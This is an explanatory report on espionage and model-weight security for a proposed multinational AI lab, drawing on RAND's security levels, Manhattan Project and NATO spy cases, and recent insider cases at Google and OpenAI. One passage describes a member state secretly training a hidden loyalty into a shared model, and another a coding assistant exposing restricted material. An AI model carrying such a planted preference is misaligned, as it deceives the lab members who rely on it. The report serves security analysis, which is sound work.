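# Espionage and Weight Security Inside a Multinational AI Lab

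## What a multinational AI lab would have to protect, and from whom

A multinational AI lab is a proposed institution in which several governments would jointly fund, staff and govern the development of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Its advocates cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus as evidence that states can build expensive technology together. Unlike a particle collider, a frontier model can be run, modified and used against the people who paid for it by anyone with a copy and enough hardware. Private AI companies already try to guard their models against outsiders. A multinational lab would have to do the same, and because the states that might found it do not fully trust one another, it would also have to guard its models against some of the people they send to work there and sit on its board.

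### The labs on paper

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is unusually specific and includes voting shares and a draft treaty. Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. Nine states would found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would do the development under contract. Half of the computing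 capacity would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The other eight founders would together hold 15 percent of the equity, and later members could buy up to 23 percent. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block any of them, as could any four founders together. Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would get a seat on the board. Forethought would encourage China to join as a later member, so the board could eventually include open rivals.

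*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a lab that includes neither the United States nor China. It is written for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could pool their computing capacity, researchers and data. By its estimate, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Talent is spread more widely. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the lab would try to "call home" many of them. It would also minimize its use of foreign-owned or foreign-based computing capacity.

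The security problem depends a good deal on which countries are members. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites press reports of 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. A bridge-power lab would face both states as outsiders, whereas in Forethought's plan the US is the largest shareholder and China may buy in.

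Forethought concedes that involving more actors could make information security harder than in a purely American project, though it expects government involvement to make security better than private companies achieve. A single-nation project would also face security problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers an AGI project under direct US government control and lists theft of the model and internal power grabs among the crises to plan for.

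### What a thief would gain

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. Developers who keep weights private let users send inputs and receive outputs through a website or programming interface. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that anyone who holds the weights can customise the model outside the developer's control. RAND treats weights as the asset most worth guarding because using a model costs so little compared with making it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the hardware to run the model and its architecture (its basic layout), which the weights may reveal. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. The defender's one natural advantage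 is that frontier weights fill terabytes, and large transfers are easier to notice and slow down.

Algorithmic insights have no such bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Experts at the team's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, but with them can apply it to every later model as well. Members of a multinational lab would be well placed to do this, since they would join because they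 have some of those resources.

Training data is less valuable to steal, because much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers and no developer controls that part exclusively. The expensive part is the material that experts label and annotate by hand. Abecassis and colleagues also propose adding proprietary datasets from member nations and, in some cases, their industries. A thief would get the experts' labelling without paying for it, and a member that had contributed sensitive national records would lose control of them.

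A lab's code implements its insights. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, and anyone who copies it doesn't have to rebuild it from a description. An intruder can also search the code for flaws that give access to the weights.

### Attackers and defences on RAND's scale

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and pairs each with a security level (SL) that should stop it. The figures describe a single operation.

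| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Who this includes | Goal of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
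| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state resources | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

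RAND's security levels quickly become more demanding. At SL2 the weights are stored only on servers, not laptops, but RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for that level while calling them one of its biggest remaining risks. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and SL5 adds a completely isolated network with eight independent layers of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for insights.

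Industry commitments have been well below the top of this scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge to protect models open to dangerous misuse with security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, but it requires limited connectivity and fixed software. The design protects trained models while they run, but does not solve the harder problem of securing a research lab where hundreds of people change the model every day. Experts also disagree about the top of the scale. Some told RAND that SL3 would suffice against everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

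The budgets date from 2024 and count human labour. If AI does part of the hacking, a smaller team can mount the same class of operation, so the dollar thresholds are best read as upper estimates. A lab's own AI tools also create openings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the codebase may show restricted material to someone not authorised to see it.

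RAND counted one publicly known case by 2024, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model appeared online in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked. Neither model is known to have been stolen by a foreign state. The lack of known state thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

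### Why a member is harder to stop than an outsider

RAND puts insiders in the third class (OC3), alongside crime syndicates, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. It describes insiders as having significant access but far less money and skill than a professional team, and its example is a senior member of the research staff. An employee who works for a member state's intelligence service has the same access, plus the support of an OC4 or OC5 organisation that can supply software flaws unknown to any vendor, intercept communications and offer legal cover at home.

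RAND's top classes technically cover this combination already, since each class includes the abilities of those below it and a capable state can plant or recruit an employee. But planting someone takes a lot of effort. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the attackers in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz facility. A member state of a joint lab would only have to nominate someone for a post.

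Some standard defences also stop making sense in a multinational lab. SL4 calls for vetting investors and anyone else in a position of influence, but here the investors are the member states, and their representatives on the board would approve the security budget and might well read the incident reports. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil. Forethought's plan would spread data centres over several host states, each with police powers over its own site.

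A company that catches a thief can dismiss them, but a multinational lab that expels a member state for stealing may lose a data centre, a share of its budget and perhaps its supply of chips. In Forethought's draft treaty, enforcing the agreement is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent, so the other members could never reach two-thirds against it unless the rules barred a state from voting on its own case.

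Membership weakens the motive to steal the weights, because a member can already use the models and draws a share of the profits, and would risk both if caught. This is a fair argument against casual theft, and it probably holds best among states that already share intelligence. It is weaker when a member doubts that its access will last. Forethought expects each participating country to fear disempowerment by the others and counts on that fear to produce checks and balances, but the same fear also gives each country a reason to keep a private copy of the weights.

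### Five kinds of harm

Copying the weights is the most familiar harm and the one RAND's original scale addresses. The copier immediately has a working model, and the other members cannot take it back.

Learning the methods is slower and harder to detect. It may not involve theft in the ordinary sense, because a researcher on loan from a member state has to understand the techniques to work with them, and remembers them afterwards. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources as the top threat to insights, above technical intrusion.

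A member could also alter the model, for instance by training in a hidden preference for its own government. Limits on outgoing traffic would not catch this, because no data need leave the building. The victims would be the other members, who would go on using the model. Forethought's draft treaty provides for constraints that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. RAND's two scales help only indirectly, since both reports concentrate on keeping secrets in and largely set aside the model's integrity. The distinction between theft and sabotage also affects how the site is built. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies different sets of the US government's rules for secure intelligence facilities depending on whether the designers fear only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms.

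Seizing a facility requires no secrecy. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND judges that a military takeover would have severe consequences for a foreign attacker because it invites retaliation, but a host state would not have to cross a border. Forethought proposes split keys and kill switches in case the United States, the leading member of its proposed multinational project, takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

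Finally, a member state could leave. The lab might legally own the models, as it would under Forethought's treaty, but the departing state would retain whatever its nationals had learned and could keep the machines on its territory. Forethought lists a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats that other democracies could use to get the United States to negotiate. A former member would start such a programme with a trained workforce, which it might have acquired without breaking any security rules.

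## Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and the end of Anglo-American atomic sharing

British and Canadian scientists contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, and a British mission worked inside American laboratories. Several people with access to the project's secrets passed them to the Soviet Union. Within a year of Japan's surrender, the United States passed a law that sharply limited what it could share with its partners. The order of events supports only part of the common claim that espionage ended the sharing.

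### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist Party member who fled to Britain in 1933. During the war, Britain interned him as an enemy national, sent him to Canada and then let him return to Edinburgh. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working on the bomb in Birmingham, wanted him for theoretical work. In Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, Peierls recalls "some difficulty about security clearance" at first, and says officials told him not to let Fuchs know what the work was. Fuchs still joined the British project in 1941. By the end of that year he had offered its secrets to the Soviet Union, according to *Klaus Fuchs* by the British security service, MI5.

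In 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with the British mission. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the congressional committee that oversaw the nuclear programme, the British certified that he could be trusted, and the US Army, which ran the project, accepted their word "without further inquiry". The FBI's file on the case says that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had been assured that British Security had cleared every member of the mission. The Army never asked the FBI to investigate any of them, and under an agreement of April 1943 the FBI investigated project personnel only when military intelligence requested it. This seems to conflict with AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which presents the Manhattan Project as a model of security and credits the FBI with rigorous background checks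 on all of its nearly 129,000 workers.

MI5 knew more about Fuchs than the Americans did, including pre-war allegations that he was an active communist. One of its officers reasoned that Fuchs would be rather safer in America because he would find it hard to contact communists there. While he was at Los Alamos, the British decided not to tell the Americans too much about his background. When the case became public, Senator Brien McMahon, the joint committee's chairman, assumed that the British had been unaware of Fuchs's politics, according to the newspaper report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*.

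Fuchs had very wide access. In New York in 1944 he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium isotope used in bombs, and he was one of three Britons who could see every phase of that work at Columbia University. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where he stayed until June 1946. He helped make the first bombs and learned about plans for better ones, including early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. He gave extensive written data to Harry Gold, an American courier for Soviet intelligence. After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory, and kept spying there.

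Fuchs also got a second American clearance. On 22 October 1947 a British government office in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, to clear him for a visit, and the commission did so sixteen days later. The FBI found no sign that anyone had asked it to check his name. In a note now in the Truman Library (1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson recorded a slightly different version he had heard, that the commission had accepted Fuchs on the strength of letters he presented himself and had neglected the regular security channels. But the commission was following its usual policy. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, told the FBI that this policy was "to accept British and Canadian investigations and clearances of their own personnel", just as those countries accepted American ones.

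Fuchs was caught through codebreaking rather than vetting. American codebreakers working on Venona, a project to read Soviet cables, found reports of meetings with a source codenamed REST. In August 1949 the FBI obtained a paper that the source had handed over, written by K. Fuchs. MI5 opened his mail and tapped his telephone but learned nothing incriminating. The British could not reveal Venona in court, so they needed a confession, and an MI5 interrogator obtained one in January 1950. Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. According to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, he had remained in contact with his Soviet handlers until 1949.

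### Nunn May, Greenglass and Hall

Alan Nunn May was British by birth and had been a communist before the war. He joined the British atomic project in 1942 and moved the next year to the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, where he became a senior nuclear physicist. He visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times, presumably under the same system of accepted British and Canadian clearances. There he learned about problems the Americans had solved in building reactors to make plutonium, the other bomb material. He gave a Soviet officer laboratory samples of two uranium isotopes and wrote a general report on what he knew of atomic energy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the information had helped the Soviets much more than the samples. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, exposed him by defecting in late 1945 with papers that revealed a Canadian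 spy ring. Nunn May was by then lecturing in London, where police arrested him in early 1946. He was sentenced to ten years in prison and served about six.

Screening by nationality would not have stopped David Greenglass, a machinist from New York and an Army sergeant whom the Army was responsible for clearing. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16. At Los Alamos from August 1944, he worked on moulds for the explosive lenses that set off a plutonium bomb, and he eventually became foreman of a machine shop. He gave Gold sketches and descriptions of the moulds, a list of scientists at the laboratory and another of people there who might agree to spy. He testified that he had also passed on a diagram of the bomb. He had learned much more than his job required, despite the laboratory's rules on compartmentalization. He left the Army in 1946, and investigators did not catch him until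 June 1950, after Fuchs had led them to Gold and Gold had led them to Greenglass.

Theodore Hall, a Harvard-trained physicist who was 19 when the bombs fell on Japan, was another American whom the Army was responsible for clearing. At Los Alamos he worked on both types of bomb. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, along with several processes for purifying plutonium, and his Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, acted as courier. The joint committee's 1951 study does not list Hall among the known spies. Decoded cables eventually led the FBI to him, but the United States never prosecuted him, and his spying became widely known only in the 1990s. He died in England in 1999.

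A ban on foreigners would therefore have kept out Fuchs, probably the most damaging of the four, and limited what Nunn May could learn on his visits. It would have left two spies at the weapons laboratory, one of whom could describe the plutonium bomb in detail. The project would also have lost the British mission's scientists.

### How much time the Soviet programme saved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The estimate covered Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist from the Anglo-Canadian team who disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled, but it counted everything he knew as lost. Its best example of a saving was uranium separation. The United States had built three plants, each using a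 different process, before it found that gaseous diffusion was far better than the others. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion, so his information could spare the Soviets some expensive false starts.

Earl Long, a Chicago chemist who had worked with Fuchs, gave a lower estimate. He thought Fuchs knew enough to advance the Soviet timetable by a year, according to The Press's *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). The two estimates don't directly conflict, because Long was judging one man and the committee was judging four. Both date from before anyone could compare them with Soviet records.

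The committee also argued that the American project would have been at least 18 months further on if it had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. One weakness in this argument is that a design saves less time in a country short of uranium or of factories to process it, and the committee itself recognised that producing the material in quantity was a separate problem from designing the weapon. The Soviets also had to decide whether to believe what they received. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that in 1941 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that reports of British and American atomic research were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. On the other hand, the committee left out Hall, and including him would raise the estimate, since he supplied a description of the bomb that the Soviets could compare with Fuchs's. A saving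 of a year or more is plausible, but the evidence is too thin to treat 18 months as a minimum.

### How the sharing broke down before anyone suspected Fuchs

Anglo-American exchange had already failed once, in 1942, before any of these spies had been discovered. *The British Mission*, a history of the British contribution, gives several reasons. The British had been ambivalent about merging the two projects. By August, when they offered closer cooperation, the Americans probably no longer thought the British had much to contribute. The US Army had also taken over the American work and imposed a rigid security system that severely restricted exchange.

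President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill repaired the arrangement in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Members of a Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers would exchange information on all parts of the project. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully with each other. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case. Churchill also let the American president set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially after the war. In a further understanding in September 1944, the two leaders called for full collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

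*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a 1950s State Department memorandum by R. Gordon Arneson, describes the dispute that followed. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. American officials doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also worried that the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new agreement, and that the publicity could damage talks on international control of atomic energy. The negotiations in the Combined Policy Committee ended without agreement in April 1946. President Truman told Prime Minister Attlee that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic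 science, not the design and construction of plants.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it on 20 December 1945. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The act mainly addressed whether civilians or the military should control nuclear weapons and nuclear power at home. But it also restricted the release of atomic information to other countries, and made no exception for the wartime partners.

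When they voted, legislators knew about one atomic spy, Nunn May, but not the other three. His arrest had received wide press attention while the bill was before Congress, and it probably strengthened the case for secrecy. Fuchs was still in North America when the Senate voted. By then the executive branch was already refusing Britain the help it most wanted, for reasons of military exposure and diplomacy. So espionage may have made the law stricter, but it cannot fully explain the end of the wartime exchange. Arneson's account of the break never mentions spies, though this is only weak evidence because he wrote it within a day to brief a colleague.

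Some sharing resumed in January 1948 despite a known case of espionage, largely because the United States needed uranium. An interim deal had split new ore equally between the two countries, which left Britain with more than it could use and the United States with too little. The United States wanted the British stockpile and a larger share of ore from the Belgian Congo. The new agreement, known as the modus vivendi, replaced the Quebec Agreement, gave the Americans most of the available ore and allowed exchange in nine areas as far as each country's laws permitted. According to Arneson, the 1946 Act continued to hold the United States back.

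### The talks that Fuchs's arrest interrupted

By 1949 a much wider agreement seemed possible. In March the British ambassador told Acheson that at least half a dozen American sources had led him to expect broad talks on atomic energy, according to the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). Negotiations with Britain and Canada followed that autumn. American negotiators proposed a combined weapons effort centred on the United States. In a letter in the US State Department's files, they argued that Britain could still make components at home where this served the joint programme. The second stage of the talks began on 28 November and was still going on in mid-December, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1949).

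Then the British arrested Fuchs, and the talks stopped. *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British Foreign Office's historians, concludes that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, which American reluctance to share had already strained. But some members of Congress immediately predicted new opposition to sharing weapons secrets. The arrest also came a few weeks after Britain had angered Washington by recognising Communist China. No one can know whether the talks would have succeeded otherwise, since they had produced no agreement in their first months and the American plan would have limited Britain's independence.

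The damage lasted for some years. In the early 1950s Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told its advisers that Britain now ran full background investigations on new applicants and had agreed to investigate existing staff. He still thought exchanges with Britain would be very difficult in the atmosphere of the time, even where an amendment to the 1946 Act appeared to make them legal.

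The United States and Britain resumed full exchange under the Mutual Defence Agreement, signed on 3 July 1958, which allows them to trade nuclear materials, technology and information. By then Britain had built its own atomic bomb, partly from what its scientists remembered, and had tested thermonuclear weapons, so the United States had less to protect from Britain and more to gain from working with it. Espionage did not end the sharing in 1946, but it was largely why the partnership was not restored in 1950, when the Fuchs case halted an attempt to rebuild it and made the next attempt harder.

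### Accepting a partner's clearances

Mutual acceptance of clearances was quick, and it spared each government from investigating people whose lives and records were mostly in another country. But an American official who received a British clearance saw only the conclusion. In March 1950 the FBI suggested to the Attorney General that a foreign agency clearing someone for American atomic work should send a documented report, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire the FBI could see. Under such a rule, the British would have had to either disclose the allegations against Fuchs or deliberately leave them out.

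Disclosing the allegations against Fuchs might not have kept him out of the project. After the war MI5 reviewed his record, including those allegations, found nothing incriminating and left him in place at Harwell. A second investigation would have helped mainly by bringing together information that no single agency had combined. By September 1949 the FBI knew that Fuchs's name was in Israel Halperin's notebook and on a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, and that his brother-in-law in Massachusetts had belonged to the Communist Party. But the Army itself had cleared Greenglass despite his time in the Young Communist League, so replacing a partner's checks with one's own does not fully solve the problem.

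The government that vouches for someone may also control what happens if that trust proves misplaced. Fuchs was in British custody, and the FBI could not question him until 20 May 1950, more than fifteen weeks after his arrest. MI5 cited British court procedure and the risk of upsetting its own interrogator's relationship with him, though it passed on the leads from his confession immediately. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for his American contacts. When its agents questioned him, he identified Gold from photographs, and Greenglass's arrest followed in June.

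If members of Forethought's proposed multinational AI project accepted one another's clearances, each of the nine founders would depend on eight other governments in this way. The lab could also face a worse case than that of Fuchs. Britain did not know Fuchs was a spy, and it investigated and prosecuted him once the evidence pointed to him. A member state that placed its own agent in the lab would issue the agent's clearance, hold the personal records and decide whether anyone could question the suspect.

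## Vetting staff who are cleared by their own governments

Each of NATO's 32 member states investigates and clears its own nationals, and the others accept the result. The Manhattan Project relied on the same kind of trust when it admitted the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. Private AI companies screen their own staff, but without access to police or intelligence files. A multinational AI lab could borrow from either model, though both have let in people who later betrayed their employers.

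### How NATO clears people

NATO's members have agreed on a security policy that sets minimum standards for protecting the alliance's secrets. The policy classifies information into four grades, from lowest to highest: NATO Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Cosmic Top Secret. Anyone who needs to see material graded Confidential or above must first hold a clearance.

The national security authority in a person's own country, which is responsible for NATO secrets there, arranges an investigation into things such as the person's identity, criminal record, finances and foreign ties. The investigation goes deeper for the highest grade of clearance. The same authority then decides whether to grant the NATO clearance and certifies the result. NATO bodies and the other members accept the certificate without repeating the investigation. The holder still needs a security briefing, as well as a work-related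 reason to see any particular document, and the home authority has to review the clearance periodically. The NATO Office of Security coordinates the system and inspects how members protect NATO information, but it relies on the members for background investigations.

The arrangement has the same convenience and weakness as the wartime clearances, but on a larger scale. A secret shared among 32 states is only as safe as the least careful of them keeps it. Common standards specify what every member should check, and inspections can show whether a member has the right procedures, but neither shows how thoroughly an investigator worked on a particular case.

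German investigators also check whether a German is loyal to Germany. Nobody determines whether that person would put Canada's interests first if the two countries disagreed, and Canada has no practical way to find out. This matters little in an alliance whose members mainly fear the same outsiders, but the countries founding a joint AI lab would also fear each other.

### Three spies with valid clearances

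East Germany's foreign intelligence service recruited Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, while he was a student in the late 1960s. He joined NATO's headquarters in 1977 and worked in its economics directorate. Under the codename Topaz, he passed his handlers large numbers of documents until 1989, including some classified Cosmic Top Secret. He was exposed only because East Germany collapsed. A former East German intelligence officer told Western investigators about an agent called Topaz, and the service's files later helped them identify him. Police arrested Rupp in 1993, and a German court sentenced him to 12 years in prison the next year.

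Herman Simm ran the security department of Estonia's defence ministry, whose work included clearances for people handling NATO secrets. A former KGB officer recruited him for Russia's foreign intelligence service in 1995, nine years before Estonia joined NATO. For part of his time as a spy, other NATO members were accepting clearance certificates from a system he helped to run. A second Russian handler later posed as a Portuguese businessman, and reportedly drew attention to himself by trying to recruit someone else. Estonia arrested Simm in 2008, and a court sentenced him in 2009 to twelve and a half years in prison.

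Frederico Carvalhão Gil was an officer in Portugal's domestic intelligence service with access to NATO and European Union material. His own service suspected a leak and put him under surveillance. In May 2016 Italian police arrested him in Rome while he was selling documents to a Russian intelligence officer. A Lisbon court sentenced him in 2018 to seven years and four months. How long he had been spying is less clear than for Rupp or Simm.

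All three were citizens of NATO countries working for states outside the alliance, so a rule that admitted only members' nationals would have admitted all of them. Rupp and Simm each spied for more than a decade, and it took counterintelligence work to find all three. A failure rate for vetting cannot be calculated from three known cases, because nobody knows how many spies vetting kept out or how many were never caught.

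Rupp, Simm and Carvalhão Gil all had to deceive their own governments, whereas a member state that placed an agent in a joint lab would be taking part in the deception.

### Linwei Ding at Google

AI companies have also had insider cases. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese national living in California, with stealing AI trade secrets from Google. According to the indictment, he moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

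A check at hiring cannot find an affiliation that begins later. Repeated screening and rules on outside work might have led Ding's employer to ask about other affiliations, but both depend heavily on what an employee discloses, and he was concealing his ties to the Chinese companies.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The facts are much less settled in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies it as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, made by a Chinese company. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, the Justice Department says the device was concealed in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television around 28 September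 2026 and discovered two days later. Police arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes an October memorandum in which prosecutors allege that the former engineer encrypted the memory card and altered the device so that no data could pass between it and the television. They also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to learn how to build a voice-activated recorder.

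At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, the Financial Times reported an alleged total of more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government. A recorder in place for two days could have captured at most 48 hours. If both accounts are right, Alfozan must have made most of the recordings earlier or with other equipment. Prosecutors say his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

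A filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) alleges that the engineer sorted his recordings by date, renamed them by subject, had AI transcribe some of them and apparently uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Investigators also found a photograph on his phone of what looked like the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

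Prosecutors emphasize his Saudi contacts. They say he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the royal family, who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. They say he agreed but would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. Antena 3 adds that he was in touch with Saudi Arabia's communications minister and repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with that ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. This does not establish that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to record anything. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) reports that the October filing does not say whether the royal told him to plant a device or steal information.

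Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Prosecutors took his one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October as a sign that he meant to flee. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports his lawyers' reply that he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend about two months of paternity leave there. He also had an interview for American citizenship in November. After his arrest, a Saudi military officer booked new flights for Alfozan's wife and son. The defence says the officer is related to her by marriage, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays the Wall Street Journal.

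The indictment of 27 October charges the defendant with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that the indictment does not include economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but they later said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, said on 24 November that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and released him on a $1 million bond.

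The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The conversations in that room could still have been valuable, because they often covered unpublished research and dealings with governments.

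A background check in 2025 would probably have found little cause for concern. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, had studied at MIT and had no criminal record. Some of the Saudi contacts might have come up, but a successful Saudi engineer in California could know Saudi officials for legitimate reasons, and the communications minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted. The device eventually turned up during what Antena 3 describes as a routine check of the premises.

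The Saudi consulate offered to pay Alfozan's bail, and the judge asked in October whether the Saudi government would simply reimburse him if he fled. According to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), the United States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty, and prosecutors cited an earlier suspect, the former Twitter employee Ali Alzabarah, who left the United States before he could be charged with helping Saudi officials. A multinational lab would have the same problem with any member country that refuses to extradite its own citizens.

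### The SL5 standard's five tiers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft for stopping top-priority state operations, contains the most detailed public plan for vetting staff at an AI company. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on how much access the position gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. Each higher level has stricter obligations and checks.

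| Level | Main obligations | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, baseline corporate access | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1, with rescreening more frequent at each higher level |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring than at SenL-2 |
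| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; acceptance that critical operations need two people | Verified interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | Special protocols for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job | Interviews as for SenL-4; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; rescreening every 13 months |

Staff at every level fill in what the standard calls a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the US government's long security clearance questionnaire, which covers past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts and other matters. A company can copy the questions, but it can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files.

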